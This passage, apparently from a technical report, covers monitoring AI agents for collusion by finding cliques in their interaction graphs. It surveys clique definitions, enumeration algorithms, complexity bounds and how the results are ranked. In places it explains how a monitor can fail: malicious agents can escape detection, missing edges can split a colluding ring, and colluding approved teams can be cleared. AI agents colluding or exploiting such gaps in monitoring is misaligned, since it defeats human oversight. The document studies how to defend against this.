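These definitions allow different patterns of missing edges. A group of ten agents has 45 pairs. It is still a 2-plex with five edges missing if no agent is missing more than one, but two missing edges disqualify it if they share an agent. The quasi-clique definition with γ = 0.8 allows both cases, but it also allows a clique of nine agents plus a tenth with no edges to them, because 36 of the 45 pairs are connected, which is exactly 0.8.

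Looser definitions also match more innocent groups. F, G and H aren't a clique, because F and H share no edge, but they are a 2-plex. In this small graph, group size still helps identify the colluders, because ABCD is the only 2-plex with four members.

These relaxed definitions of a clique allow for a few missing edges, but they don't help much in detecting a star, a group whose members deal mostly with one coordinator. A star of ten agents has a density of only 0.2, and the monitor would have to allow 9-plexes to include it.

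### Innocent agents seldom form cliques

An honest project team that shares a group chat or a code repository is the simplest example of a clique that isn't colluding. In Mohsin and Rahman's paper, the honest groups with a private channel could have exactly the same message graph as the colluders.

Copies of one model can form a clique without any contact if the edges represent similar behaviour. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded two copies for giving different answers, the copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people.

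Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, show how badly this can mislead a monitor. They had ten copies of a model bet on the answers to questions, and told some of them to bet against the truth. They then measured how strongly the agents' errors correlated:

| Pair of agents | Average correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| Two honest agents | 0.70 |
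| Two malicious agents | 0.34 |
| One honest, one malicious | −0.33 |

If every pair's correlation equaled the average for its type, and the monitor drew an edge wherever the correlation exceeded 0.5, the honest agents would form a clique and the malicious agents would have no edges. A monitor looking for a colluding ring would therefore pick out the wrong group. The malicious agents weren't quite a ring, though, because they followed a shared instruction separately.

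Using different models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. When Begin and colleagues ran agents separately, the correlation averaged 0.68 between agents using the same model and 0.40 between agents using different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions, although some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same company resemble each other more than models from different companies do.

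One defense of the premise is that the monitor should compare copies with other copies. If honest copies normally have a correlation of 0.7, only a much higher value should produce an edge. In the betting experiment this would remove the honest clique, but it wouldn't reveal the malicious agents, because they differed by their negative correlation with the honest ones, which a rule that joins similar agents ignores. The choice of baseline is also partly a matter of judgment. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that apparent excess agreement between models can almost disappear when the analyst makes different choices.

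To rule out project teams, the monitor can use a list of which agents have permission to work together, and investigate only the cliques that the list doesn't cover. This would clear DEF in the example, but it would also clear an approved team that had started to collude.

### What a clique is evidence of

Whether each of these groups forms a clique depends on the edges:

| Group | Edges that can make it a clique | Edges that usually don't |
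|---|---|---|
| Ring run by one coordinator | Shared objects or similar actions, if the members do the same job | Direct messages |
| Chain | Similar decisions, if each agent copies the one before | Direct messages |
| Users of a message board | Use of the same board | Messages addressed to one agent |
| Copies of one model working alone | Similar actions | Direct messages |
| Honest project team | Group chat or shared files | Similar actions, if the members do different jobs |

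A clique is neither necessary nor sufficient for collusion. It is evidence that every pair in the group has the relation that the edges represent. This pattern often has a common cause, which may be a secret plan but may also be a chat channel, a popular page, an assigned task or a shared model.

A clique is stronger evidence of collusion when colluding groups form cliques much more often than honest groups do. Suppose 1% of groups collude, and 60% of colluding groups and 30% of honest ones form cliques. A group that forms a clique then has about a 2% probability of colluding. If every colluding group formed a clique, this would rise only to about 3%. But if the monitor found a kind of edge for which 60% of colluding groups and only 1% of honest ones formed cliques, the probability would be about 38%. When collusion is rare, choosing edges that seldom connect all the members of an honest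 group helps more than ensuring that every colluding group forms a clique.

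## Listing all maximal cliques and finding the largest

Once a monitor has chosen its edges, it can search the graph for all the maximal cliques or just one maximum clique. Both tasks can take exponential time in the worst case. But on most of the large real graphs researchers have tested, programs find a maximum clique within a minute and can often list all the maximal cliques within a few minutes.

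### The Bron–Kerbosch algorithm

Coen Bron and Joep Kerbosch published the most widely used algorithm for listing maximal cliques in 1973. It builds cliques one agent at a time and keeps three sets:

- R is the clique built so far.
- P contains the agents that could still join R. Each of them is a neighbour of everyone in R.
- X contains agents that are also neighbours of everyone in R, but that the program has already tried.

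If P and X are both empty, no agent is a neighbour of everyone in R, so R is a maximal clique. If P is empty but X isn't, then any agent in X could join R, so R isn't maximal. The program has already covered the larger clique, and it backtracks without reporting R.

Eppstein, Löffler and Strash (2010), in *Listing All Maximal Cliques in Sparse Graphs in Near-optimal Time*, give the algorithm in essentially this form, where N(v) is the set of v's neighbours:

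```
List(R, P, X):
    if P and X are both empty:
        report R as a maximal clique
        return
    choose a pivot u in P or X with the most neighbours in P
    for each v in P that is not a neighbour of u:
        List(R + v, P ∩ N(v), X ∩ N(v))
        move v from P to X
```

The program starts with every agent in P and none in R or X. It only has to try adding the pivot u and the agents that aren't u's neighbours. A clique made up only of u's neighbours isn't maximal, because u could join it, so every maximal clique contains either u or an agent that isn't u's neighbour.

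In the example graph with agents A to H, agent D has the most neighbours, so it is the first pivot. The program tries D and the two agents that aren't its neighbours, G and H, and skips D's five neighbours. The table shows every call the program makes, with ties between pivots broken alphabetically.

| R | P | X | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | A to H | empty | pivot D, so try D, G and H |
| D | A, B, C, E, F | empty | pivot A, so try A, E and F |
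| D, A | B, C | empty | pivot B, so try B |
| D, A, B | C | empty | pivot C, so try C |
| D, A, B, C | empty | empty | report ABCD |
| D, E | F | empty | pivot F, so try F |
| D, E, F | empty | empty | report DEF |
| D, F | empty | E | nothing to report |
| G | F, H | empty | pivot F, so try F and H |
| G, F | empty | empty | report FG |
| G, H | empty | empty | report GH |
| H | empty | G | nothing to report |

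The row for D and F shows how X keeps the program from reporting a clique that isn't maximal. The program has already tried E with D, so E is in X. Since E is a neighbour of both D and F, the pair DF is part of a larger clique. Without a pivot, the program would build every clique in the graph, maximal or not, which would take 26 calls instead of 12.

### How many maximal cliques a graph can have

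Listing all maximal cliques takes at least as long as writing them down, so the running time depends on how many there are. *On Cliques in Graphs* (Moon and Moser, 1965) proves that a graph with *n* vertices has at most 3^(*n*/3) maximal cliques. A graph can reach this number if and only if *n* is a multiple of 3.

A graph of *n* agents has the most maximal cliques possible when the agents are divided into groups of three, with an edge between every two agents in different groups and none within a group. A clique can't contain two agents from the same group. If it contains no agent from some group, any agent in that group could join it. Each maximal clique therefore has exactly one agent from each group, and with three choices in each of *n*/3 groups, there are 3^(*n*/3) maximal cliques. That is 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for 30 agents and 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, for 60.

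Wood (2011), in *On the number of maximal independent sets in a graph*, gives a short proof that no graph has more. Wood's version concerns sets of vertices with no edges between them, but it works equally well for cliques, and it relies on the same fact as the pivot. Take an agent v with as many neighbours as any other, and let *s* be the number of agents that aren't its neighbours, counting v itself. Every maximal clique contains at least one of these *s* agents. Call it w. The rest of the clique is a maximal clique among w's neighbours, and w has at most *n* − *s* neighbours, because no agent has more neighbours than v. If *f*(*n*) is the largest possible number of maximal cliques, this gives

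*f*(*n*) ≤ *s* · *f*(*n* − *s*)

Suppose the bound holds for all smaller graphs. Then *f*(*n*) is at most *s* · 3^((*n* − *s*)/3), which equals 3^(*n*/3) multiplied by *s*/3^(*s*/3). This factor is 0.69 for *s* = 1, 0.96 for *s* = 2, exactly 1 for *s* = 3 and 0.92 for *s* = 4, and keeps falling for larger *s*. It never exceeds 1, so the bound also holds for *n*.

Moon and Moser instead started with a graph that has the largest possible number of maximal cliques. They took two vertices that share no edge and gave one the same neighbours as the other. In such a graph, this doesn't change the number of maximal cliques. Repeating the step eventually produces a graph whose vertices fall into groups, with edges between all vertices in different groups and none within a group. The number of maximal cliques is then the product of the group sizes. For a fixed number of vertices, this product is largest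 when the groups have three vertices each, apart from a remainder.

The worst case resembles a colluding ring with some edges missing. Alon, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aggregating maximal cliques in real-world graphs* that it is a complete graph on *n* vertices with only *n* edges removed. If 60 agents all deal with one another, they form a single maximal clique with 1,770 edges. If the monitor misses the wrong 60 edges, it finds 3.5 billion maximal cliques of 20 agents each. Real gaps in the records will rarely follow this pattern, but even a few scattered gaps can split a ring into many cliques. Suppose the monitor misses ten edges, no two of which share an agent. Every maximal clique then leaves out one agent from each of the ten pairs, so the ring appears as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 overlapping cliques of 50 agents.

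In 2006 Tomita, Tanaka and Takahashi proved that the Bron–Kerbosch algorithm with the pivot rule above runs in O(3^(*n*/3)) time, which means at most a constant times 3^(*n*/3), not counting the time to write out the cliques. Some graphs have 3^(*n*/3) maximal cliques, so no algorithm for listing them can do much better in the worst case.

Eppstein and Strash (2011), in *Listing All Maximal Cliques in Large Sparse Real-World Graphs*, timed this algorithm on the worst-case graphs. It took 0.04 seconds on the graph with 30 vertices and 67 seconds on the one with 51, which has 129 million maximal cliques. Adding three vertices triples the time. At that rate, 60 agents would take half an hour and 99 agents about 92 years.

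### Why sparse graphs are easier

In a large population, most agents probably don't interact with most of the others, so the interaction graph is sparse. Degeneracy measures this sparsity. It is the smallest number *d* such that every subgraph (a set of agents and the edges between them) contains an agent with at most *d* neighbours in that subgraph.

A program can compute the degeneracy, *d*, by repeatedly removing the agent with the fewest remaining neighbours. *d* is the largest number of remaining neighbours that any agent has when it is removed. This takes time proportional to the number of agents plus the number of edges. In the example, one possible order is H, G, E, F, A, B, C, D, and the agents have 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1 and 0 remaining neighbours when removed. The degeneracy is therefore 3, although D has five neighbours in the full graph.

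Eppstein and colleagues use this order to divide the search into small parts. For each agent v, they run the Bron–Kerbosch algorithm with v in R, v's later neighbours in P, and its earlier neighbours in X. The program finds each maximal clique exactly once, in the run that starts from the clique's first member in the order. In the example, it finds GH from H, FG from G, DEF from E and ABCD from A. The runs from F, B, C and D find no maximal cliques.

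Because P never has more than *d* agents, Moon and Moser's bound limits each run to 3^(*d*/3) cliques. The whole search takes O(*d* · *n* · 3^(*d*/3)) time. The exponential part depends only on *d*, and if *d* stays the same, doubling the number of agents doubles the time bound. The table shows this bound, without its constant factor, for 100,000 agents on a computer that performs a billion steps per second.

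| Degeneracy (*d*) | 3^(*d*/3) | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39 | 39 million | 0.04 seconds |
| 30 | 59,049 | 177 billion | 3 minutes |
| 60 | 3.5 billion | 21 million billion | 242 days |

Real graphs usually have far fewer maximal cliques than this bound allows. Eppstein and Strash tested a graph of citations between 3.8 million patents, with a degeneracy of 64. The bound allows about 57 million billion maximal cliques, but the graph has only 14.8 million, and their program listed them in under a minute. In the Enron email network, with 36,692 vertices and a degeneracy of 43, the program found all 226,859 maximal cliques in 0.9 seconds.

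Denser graphs have many more cliques. In random graphs of 1,000 vertices, Eppstein and Strash counted 99,561 maximal cliques when each pair of vertices had a 10% chance of an edge, and 15.7 million when the chance was 30%. The time to list them rose from 0.1 to 22 seconds. A loose threshold for drawing edges between agents therefore makes the search slower and the list much longer.

Researchers are still improving the method. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Maximal Clique Enumeration in Structurally Sparse Graphs* (2026) also assigns each maximal clique to its first vertex in the degeneracy order, to avoid scanning a large X repeatedly. For very dense parts of the graph, it switches to an algorithm by Tsukiyama and colleagues. That algorithm takes O(*n* · *m*) time per clique listed, where *m* is the number of edges. Because the time per clique is polynomial, listing can take exponential time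 only if the graph has exponentially many maximal cliques.

Degeneracy is sometimes a poor guide to that number. A clique of 342 agents, like the one that projection creates from the wiki's front page, has a degeneracy of 341. This makes the bound enormous, even though a graph consisting only of this clique is trivial to search.

### When agents with shared neighbours are neighbours too

*Finding Cliques in Social Networks* (Fox, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2018) uses a different property, *c*-closure, which allows for large cliques. A graph is *c*-closed if every two vertices with at least *c* common neighbours are also neighbours of each other. The idea comes from social networks, where people with friends in common tend to be friends. In the Enron network, the more contacts two employees shared, the more likely it was that one had emailed the other.

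The example graph is 2-closed because any two agents with at least two common neighbours share an edge. It is not 1-closed, because A and E have one common neighbour, D, but share no edge. A graph made up of separate cliques is 1-closed, however large the cliques are.

Fox and colleagues prove that a *c*-closed graph has at most 3^((*c* − 1)/3) · *n*² maximal cliques. The proof starts by removing one agent v. Each maximal clique of the original graph corresponds to a maximal clique of the smaller graph, with v added where it fits, unless the clique contains v and its other members have a further common neighbour u that isn't a neighbour of v. In that case, the other members are all common neighbours of u and v. There are fewer than *c* of those, so Moon and Moser's bound allows at most 3^((*c* − 1)/3) such cliques for each u. There are fewer than *n* choices of u, so removing v accounts for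 at most *n* · 3^((*c* − 1)/3) additional cliques. Repeating this for all *n* agents gives the bound.

For 1,200 agents and *c* = 10, the bound is about 39 million maximal cliques. Without the closure property, Moon and Moser's bound has 191 digits.

However, a single missing edge can stop a graph from being *c*-closed for any small *c*. If the monitor misses one edge in a ring of 50, those two agents have 48 common neighbours in the ring but no edge between them, so the graph isn't *c*-closed for any *c* below 49. Fox and colleagues therefore also define a graph as weakly *c*-closed if its agents can be removed in some order such that each agent, when its turn comes, has fewer than *c* common neighbours with every remaining agent that isn't its neighbour. In the ring of 50, the two agents with the missing edge can go last, when they no longer have any common neighbours. The same bound holds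 for weakly *c*-closed graphs, and Fox and colleagues and the survey *Distribution-Free Models of Social Networks* (2020) both report that well-studied social networks are weakly *c*-closed for modest values of *c*.

It's unclear whether graphs of AI agents have this property. People with mutual friends tend to meet, but two agents that take tasks from the same coordinators may have no reason to contact each other. If a thousand workers deal with the same 20 coordinators and never with one another, the graph isn't *c*-closed for any *c* up to 20. The monitor can compute *c* for its own graph before relying on the bound.

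### Finding one largest clique

A program that only needs a maximum clique can skip much of the search. The usual method, called branch and bound, builds cliques as before but records the largest one found so far. It abandons a branch as soon as it can show that the branch contains no larger clique.

The simplest test adds the number of agents in R to the number in P. If the total is no greater than the size of the best clique so far, the branch can't produce a larger one. A stronger test colours the agents in P so that no two neighbours have the same colour. The members of a clique are all neighbours, so each needs a different colour. If *q* colours are enough for P, no clique in P has more than *q* members. The program can therefore abandon the branch when the size of R plus *q* is no greater than the best size so far. Finding the smallest number of colours is NP-hard, but any valid colouring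 gives a valid limit, so programs use a fast method that may not find the smallest number. *Instance-Aware Algorithm Selection for Maximum Clique via a Dual-Channel Graph Neural Architecture* (2025) traces the use of colouring in branch and bound to Babel and Tinhofer in 1990.

Suppose the program searches the example graph and starts with D, the agent with the most neighbours:

1. It adds A, B and C to D, and gets ABCD. The best size is now 4.
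2. It goes back to R = {D, A}, where only C is left in P. The total is 3, so it abandons the branch.
3. It goes back to R = {D}, where B, C, E and F are left. Counting agents would allow a clique of five. But two colours are enough, one for B and E and another for C and F, so no clique here has more than three members.
4. It goes back to the start, where every agent except D is left. Three colours are enough for these seven agents: one for A, E and G, one for B, F and H, and one for C. No clique without D has more than three members, so the search ends.

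The program has proved that ABCD is a maximum clique without building DEF, FG or GH. Counting the agents in P would not have stopped the search in steps 3 and 4.

### Why the largest clique is often easy to find

The difficulty of finding a maximum clique depends little on the size of the graph. In *Why Is Maximum Clique Often Easy in Practice?*, Walteros and Buchanan (2020) describe an artificial benchmark graph with 800 vertices that three algorithms failed to solve within four hours. Their program took 16 seconds on a web graph with 18.5 million vertices and 262 million edges.

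They explain this by comparing the largest clique with the degeneracy. In a clique of *s* agents everyone has *s* − 1 neighbours, so a graph with degeneracy *d* can't contain a clique of more than *d* + 1. If ω is the size of the largest clique, the difference

*g* = (*d* + 1) − ω

is the clique-core gap. It is 0 in the example, where *d* is 3 and ω is 4. It is also 0 in the web graph, but 465 in the benchmark graph.

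A small gap makes the search easy because the program has few agents to discard. To check for a clique with *d* + 1 − *p* members, it takes each agent in the degeneracy order and examines its later neighbours. There are at most *d* of these, and a clique that begins with that agent must include at least *d* − *p* of them, so the program can discard at most *p*. If two of the later neighbours share no edge, they can't both be in the clique, so the program tries discarding each in turn. Repeating this step gives at most 2^*p* combinations, and a better method reduces this to about 1.28^*p*.

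The total time is at most 1.28^*g* times a polynomial in the size of the graph. The first factor is only 12 for a gap of 10, but it has 50 digits for a gap of 465. In slides about the same work, Walteros and Buchanan report that the program solved 14 of 60 test graphs in linear time and 33 of the other 46 in under a second. A large gap doesn't always make a graph hard, though. The program took 37 seconds to solve a network of Wikipedia users, which has a gap of 106.

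This helps a monitor if the ring is the most tightly connected group in the graph, because the gap is then likely to be small. It helps less when a ring of 20 is in a busy graph with a degeneracy of 100, because the gap is 81 even if the ring is the largest clique.

### Running times on large graphs

Newer programs are faster still. *Less is More* (Vandierendonck, 2025) tested a parallel branch-and-bound program on 28 graphs, using 128 threads. The program found a maximum clique in under a second on 17 of them and in under a minute on 27. The largest social network in the test, with 125 million vertices and about 2.6 billion edges, took 50 seconds. The remaining graph, from the photo site Flickr, has only 1.7 million vertices but a gap of 471. It took almost eight minutes, although an older program with different rules for discarding vertices needed 34 seconds.

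Listing all the maximal cliques is much slower than finding one maximum clique. Alon and colleagues ran a standard listing program on 16 graphs they had chosen as challenging, with a limit of five hours, and it finished on 12. The table compares their times with those Vandierendonck measured for an older program that finds one maximum clique. Both programs used a single thread, but they ran on different computers.

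| Graph | Vertices | Edges | Degeneracy | Time to list all maximal cliques | Time to find a maximum clique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent citations | 3.8 million | 17 million | 64 | 27 seconds (14.8 million cliques) | 1.2 seconds |
| Pokec social network | 1.6 million | 22 million | 47 | 1 minute (19.4 million) | 1.8 seconds |
| Wikipedia talk pages | 2.4 million | 5 million | 131 | 4 minutes (86.3 million) | 1.1 seconds |
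| Orkut social network | 3.1 million | 117 million | 253 | unfinished after 5 hours | 20 seconds |
| Film actors | 1.1 million | 56 million | 2,208 | unfinished after 5 hours | 0.6 seconds |

All of these graphs are far larger than the July message board, which had roughly 1,200 agents. Alon and colleagues also tested an email network closer to that size, with about 1,000 people. The listing program found the network's 43,000 maximal cliques in 0.07 seconds. For a population of this size, computing time is unlikely to be the problem unless the graph is very dense.

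Programs can also search for a largest group that lacks at most a given number of edges. The program in *Revisiting the Maximum Defective Clique Problem* (2026) took 0.5 seconds on a graph with 2 million vertices and 7 million edges when it allowed five missing edges, and 1.7 seconds when it allowed 20. On a graph with 106 million edges, the times were 104 and 147 seconds. A monitor with imperfect records can therefore search for one largest near-clique in a moderate amount of time.

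Listing all the near-cliques is harder. Alon and colleagues tried a program that lists every maximal group with at least a given density, but it failed to finish within five hours on most of their graphs. It did finish on the small email network, but with a minimum density of 0.9 it produced millions of groups, compared with 43,000 maximal cliques.

### From a list of cliques to a list of suspects

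Finding a maximum clique is fast, but the largest clique may come from a popular page or an honest team, in which case the result misses any smaller colluding ring elsewhere. To catch more than the largest group, a monitor has to list the maximal cliques, or at least those above a certain size.

Setting a minimum clique size makes listing faster. Every clique of four or more agents lies inside the 3-core, so a monitor that ignores smaller cliques only has to search there. A program finds the 3-core by repeatedly deleting any agent with fewer than three neighbours, which in the example leaves only the ring. Alon and colleagues applied the same step to a graph of Twitter users and reduced it from 1.5 billion edges to roughly 260 million. However, the monitor will miss any ring below the minimum size.

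Even a quick search can produce too many cliques to check by hand. At one minute each, the 43,000 cliques in the email network would take a person over 700 hours. Many of the cliques are nearly the same. One person in that network belongs to about 16,000 of them, and one user in the Wikipedia graph belongs to 32.3 million of that graph's cliques.

Alon and colleagues therefore merge overlapping cliques into clusters. They choose a minimum density ρ and look for clusters that each have at least this density and together contain every maximal clique. Their algorithm, much like Bron–Kerbosch, keeps track of a clique and a set of candidates that are neighbours of all its members. But when the clique and its candidates together reach density ρ, it reports them all as one cluster and stops searching that branch.

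This undoes much of the damage from missing edges. The ring of 60 with ten missing edges has 1,024 maximal cliques but a density of 0.99, so at ρ = 0.9 a single cluster covers them all. A single cluster also covers the worst-case graph of 60 agents, which has 3.5 billion maximal cliques. Merging can also save time. On a graph of the LiveJournal social network, the program produced clusters with ρ = 0.9 in about two minutes, while listing the maximal cliques had not finished after five hours.

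A lower ρ can reduce the number of clusters to review, but it can also put guilty and innocent agents in the same cluster. In the email network, ρ = 0.9 gave about 11,000 clusters and ρ = 0.5 gave 1,301, which one person could review in about 22 hours at a minute each. In the example, the six agents A to F have nine of their 15 possible edges, a density of 0.6. At ρ = 0.5 the program would report all six as one cluster, while at ρ = 0.8 it would separate the ring from the honest team.

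Ordinary clustering methods are a poor substitute for listing maximal cliques, because many of them put each agent into exactly one group. Agent D belongs to both the ring and the honest team, so at least one of them would lose a member. Alon and colleagues tested three popular clustering methods and found that, on average, only 20% to 30% of the maximal cliques lay entirely within a single cluster.

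After merging, the monitor has to decide which groups to investigate first. *Engineering Algorithms for $\ell$-Isolated Maximal Clique Enumeration* (2025) narrows the list to isolated cliques, which have few edges to the rest of the graph. In the example, the ring would rank above the honest team because only two edges (DE and DF) leave the ring and four leave the team, but in practice the order could easily be reversed. Ring members that also do their assigned work will have many edges to honest colleagues, while a legitimate team with a self-contained task may have almost none. It is probably better to set aside the groups that an approved team or a single popular page can explain, and to rank the rest by how improbable their edges are under the null model.

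## What NP-hardness rules out, and how it depends on the size of the ring

Finding a maximum clique is NP-hard, but NP-hardness concerns the worst graphs, and programs solve most large real graphs within a minute. The proof of NP-hardness constructs worst-case graphs that look very different from a typical graph of AI agents.

### From formulas to cliques

Karp's 1972 proof starts from satisfiability. In the version called 3SAT, a formula is a list of clauses, each with up to three literals connected by "or". A literal is a variable, such as *x*, or its negation, ¬*x*. The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause contains at least one true literal. Every problem in NP reduces to 3SAT in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT would prove that P = NP.

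The reduction turns a formula into a graph, with one vertex for each literal in each clause. Two vertices share an edge if they come from different clauses and their literals don't contradict each other. Take this formula with three clauses:

(*x* or *y*) and (¬*x* or *y*) and (¬*y* or *z*)

Its graph has six vertices: x₁, y₁, ¬x₂, y₂, ¬y₃ and z₃, where the small number gives the clause.

| Clauses | Edges | Contradictory pair, so no edge |
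|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | x₁–y₂, y₁–¬x₂, y₁–y₂ | x₁ and ¬x₂ |
| 1 and 3 | x₁–¬y₃, x₁–z₃, y₁–z₃ | y₁ and ¬y₃ |
| 2 and 3 | ¬x₂–¬y₃, ¬x₂–z₃, y₂–z₃ | y₂ and ¬y₃ |

The graph has three cliques of size three, and each gives a solution to the formula. The clique x₁, y₂, z₃ makes all three variables true. The clique y₁, ¬x₂, z₃ makes *y* and *z* true and *x* false. The clique y₁, y₂, z₃ makes *y* and *z* true, and *x* can be true or false.

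Conversely, given any solution, we can pick one true literal from each clause. These literals are all true at once, so they can't contradict each other, and their vertices form a clique. A formula with *m* clauses therefore has a solution exactly when its graph has a clique of *m* vertices.

If the third clause were just ¬*y*, the formula would have no solution, because *y* would have to be false and *x* would have to be both true and false. The graph would lose the vertex z₃, which belongs to all three cliques, so no clique of size three would remain.

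A program that finds maximum cliques can therefore solve 3SAT. It builds the graph, which takes polynomial time, and checks whether the largest clique has *m* vertices. If the program ran in polynomial time on every graph, P would equal NP.

The graphs from this reduction are extremely dense. Suppose a formula has 100 clauses of three literals each, and no variable appears in more than five clauses. The graph then has 300 vertices, and each is connected to all the others except the two in its own clause and at most four elsewhere, so it has at least 293 neighbours. The degeneracy is therefore at least 293, while no clique has more than 100 members, so the clique-core gap is at least 194. A population of 300 agents would produce such a graph only if nearly every agent dealt with nearly every other.

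### What follows if P ≠ NP

If P ≠ NP, every program that always finds a maximum clique takes more than polynomial time on some graphs. P versus NP was still open on 24 November 2026, when Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after an unexpectedly fast algorithm for 3SAT appeared in October, then raised it to 96% when Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP.

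Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes that result as the answer to the algebraic analogue of P versus NP, which concerns circuits that compute polynomials by adding and multiplying. The proof shows that one polynomial, the permanent of a matrix, needs circuits of more than polynomial size. It doesn't show that finding cliques is hard.

Finding cliques can be NP-hard only over an infinite family of graphs, because for any single graph a program can print a stored answer. So even a proof that P ≠ NP would establish little about a monitor's own graph. If the monitor's graphs are sparse, the time bound based on degeneracy holds whether or not P = NP.

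P ≠ NP also wouldn't show how slow the best algorithm must be. An algorithm that takes *n*^(log log *n*) steps isn't polynomial, because the exponent grows with *n*. But for 1,200 agents, with logarithms to base 2, the exponent is only about 3.4, and the algorithm would finish in about 21 seconds at a billion steps per second. Researchers have relied on stronger hypotheses than P ≠ NP to rule out algorithms like this one.

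### Searching for a ring of known size

NP-hardness concerns cliques whose size can grow with the graph. In Karp's reduction, the clique contains at least a third of all the vertices. If *k* is fixed, a monitor can look for a clique of *k* agents among *n* agents by checking every set of *k*. There are fewer than *n*^*k* such sets, which is polynomial in *n*.

For a ring of six among 10,000 agents, however, *n*⁶ is 10²⁴ steps, which would take 32 million years at a billion steps per second. The number of sets of six agents is about 720 times smaller, but checking them all would still take 44,000 years.

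A faster method uses matrix multiplication. The adjacency matrix *A* has a row and a column for each agent, with a 1 where two agents share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying *A* by itself gives the number of common neighbours of every pair of agents. If two agents share an edge and have a common neighbour, the three form a triangle, a clique of size three. Alman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force*, note that the diagonal of *A*³ sums to six times the number of triangles. In the example with agents A to H, the sum is 30, so there are five triangles: ABC, ABD, ACD, BCD and DEF.

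Nešetřil and Poljak extended this to larger cliques in 1985. To find a clique of six agents, the program builds a new graph whose vertices are pairs of neighbouring agents. It joins two pairs with an edge if their four agents are all different and form a clique. A triangle in the new graph then consists of three pairs whose six agents form a clique.

In general, each vertex of the new graph is a clique of *k*/3 agents, so there are at most *n*^(*k*/3) vertices. If multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*^ω steps, the search takes about *n*^(ω*k*/3) steps. If *k* is not divisible by three, as *Finding Small Satisfying Assignments Faster Than Brute Force* (2020) explains, the program can try all choices for the one or two agents left over, which multiplies the time by *n* or *n*².

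The exponent ω is 3 for the matrix multiplication method taught in school, which gives no advantage over checking every set. Strassen reduced it to about 2.81 in 1969. In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm with ω = 2.25. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses it as one of 372 mathematical results. With this algorithm, the search takes about *n*^(0.75*k*) steps. For six agents out of 10,000, this is 10¹⁸ steps, or 32 years.

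The table compares these times for 10,000 agents. The last column is for a sparse graph with degeneracy 30, where each agent has at most 30 later neighbours in the degeneracy order. A search for a ring of six therefore has to check at most C(30, 5) = 142,506 sets of five neighbours per agent.

| Ring size (*k*) | Checking *n*^*k* sets | Matrix method, *n*^(0.75*k*) | Sparse graph, *n* · C(30, *k* − 1) |
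|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 minutes | 1 second | 4 milliseconds |
| 6 | 32 million years | 32 years | 1.4 seconds |
| 9 | 3 × 10¹⁹ years | 32 billion years | 1 minute |
| 12 | 3 × 10³¹ years | 3 × 10¹⁹ years | 9 minutes |

The times for the matrix method leave out constant factors, which are probably enormous for the algorithm with ω = 2.25. With Strassen's exponent, the search for a ring of six would take about 900,000 years. Memory is also a problem, because 10,000 agents in a dense graph can form 50 million pairs, and a matrix with 50 million rows and columns takes up over 300 terabytes even at one bit per entry.

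*Counting 6-Cliques in O(n^{5.97}) time and O(log n) space* (Jabal Ameli, Mohrin and Nederlof, 2026) gives an algorithm that avoids the memory problem. It stores only a few counters besides the graph. But *n*^5.97 is hardly better than *n*⁶. For 10,000 agents it saves about a quarter of the steps, and constant factors would more than cancel that saving.

Further improvements in matrix multiplication may not help much. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports a proof by OpenAI that circuits using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division need at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. No such proof exists for Boolean circuits, which work on individual bits.

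Jabal Ameli and colleagues report that Vassilevska Williams and Zamir refuted the *k*-Clique conjecture in November 2026. The conjecture was that no algorithm could improve on the factor ω/3 in the exponent of *n*^(ω*k*/3). The algorithm that refutes it takes *n*^((ω/3 − *c*)*k*) time, for some constant *c* above 0 and every large enough fixed *k*. This exponent is smaller, but it still grows in proportion to the size of the ring.

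### Why the exponent probably depends on the size of the ring

For some NP-hard problems, the size of the solution doesn't have to appear in the exponent of *n*. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, compares clique with vertex cover, the problem of choosing at most *k* vertices so that every edge has at least one chosen end. A program can take any edge with no chosen end, try choosing each of its two ends in turn, and repeat. It stops each attempt after *k* choices, so it tries at most 2^*k* combinations, and the total time is 2^*k* times a polynomial whose exponent doesn't depend on *k*.

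A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT, if an algorithm can solve it in *f*(*k*) · *n*^*c* time, where *f* is any computable function and *c* is a constant. The function *f* may grow very quickly, but it adds much less to the running time than a *k* in the exponent of *n*. With 10,000 agents and *k* = 20, an algorithm that takes 2^*k* · *n*² steps would finish in about 29 hours at a billion steps per second, while one that takes *n*^*k* steps would need 10⁸⁰ steps.

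Clique is probably not fixed-parameter tractable (FPT). It is W[1]-hard, so an FPT algorithm for clique would yield one for every problem in a large class called W[1]. Molter explains that W[1] consists of exactly the problems that reduce to clique with the new *k* bounded by a function of the old one. The hypothesis FPT ≠ W[1] is therefore equivalent to clique having no FPT algorithm. It plays much the same role for fixed-size problems as P ≠ NP does for NP-hard ones, and both are unproved.

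If FPT ≠ W[1], no general method can find rings of every fixed size in time that stays close to *n*² or *n*³. But like NP-hardness, this limit applies only to the worst case, and sparse graphs remain easy, as the last column of the table shows.

Rings that include almost every agent are also easy to find. Suppose the monitor wants to know whether at least 1,190 of 1,200 agents form a clique. Whenever two remaining agents share no edge, the monitor has to leave one of them out, so it can try each option in turn, as in vertex cover. It can leave out at most ten agents, which gives at most 1,024 combinations, and checking all the pairs for every combination takes under a second in total. The hardest rings to find in dense graphs are therefore too large for the monitor to check every set of that size and too small to find by discarding a few agents.

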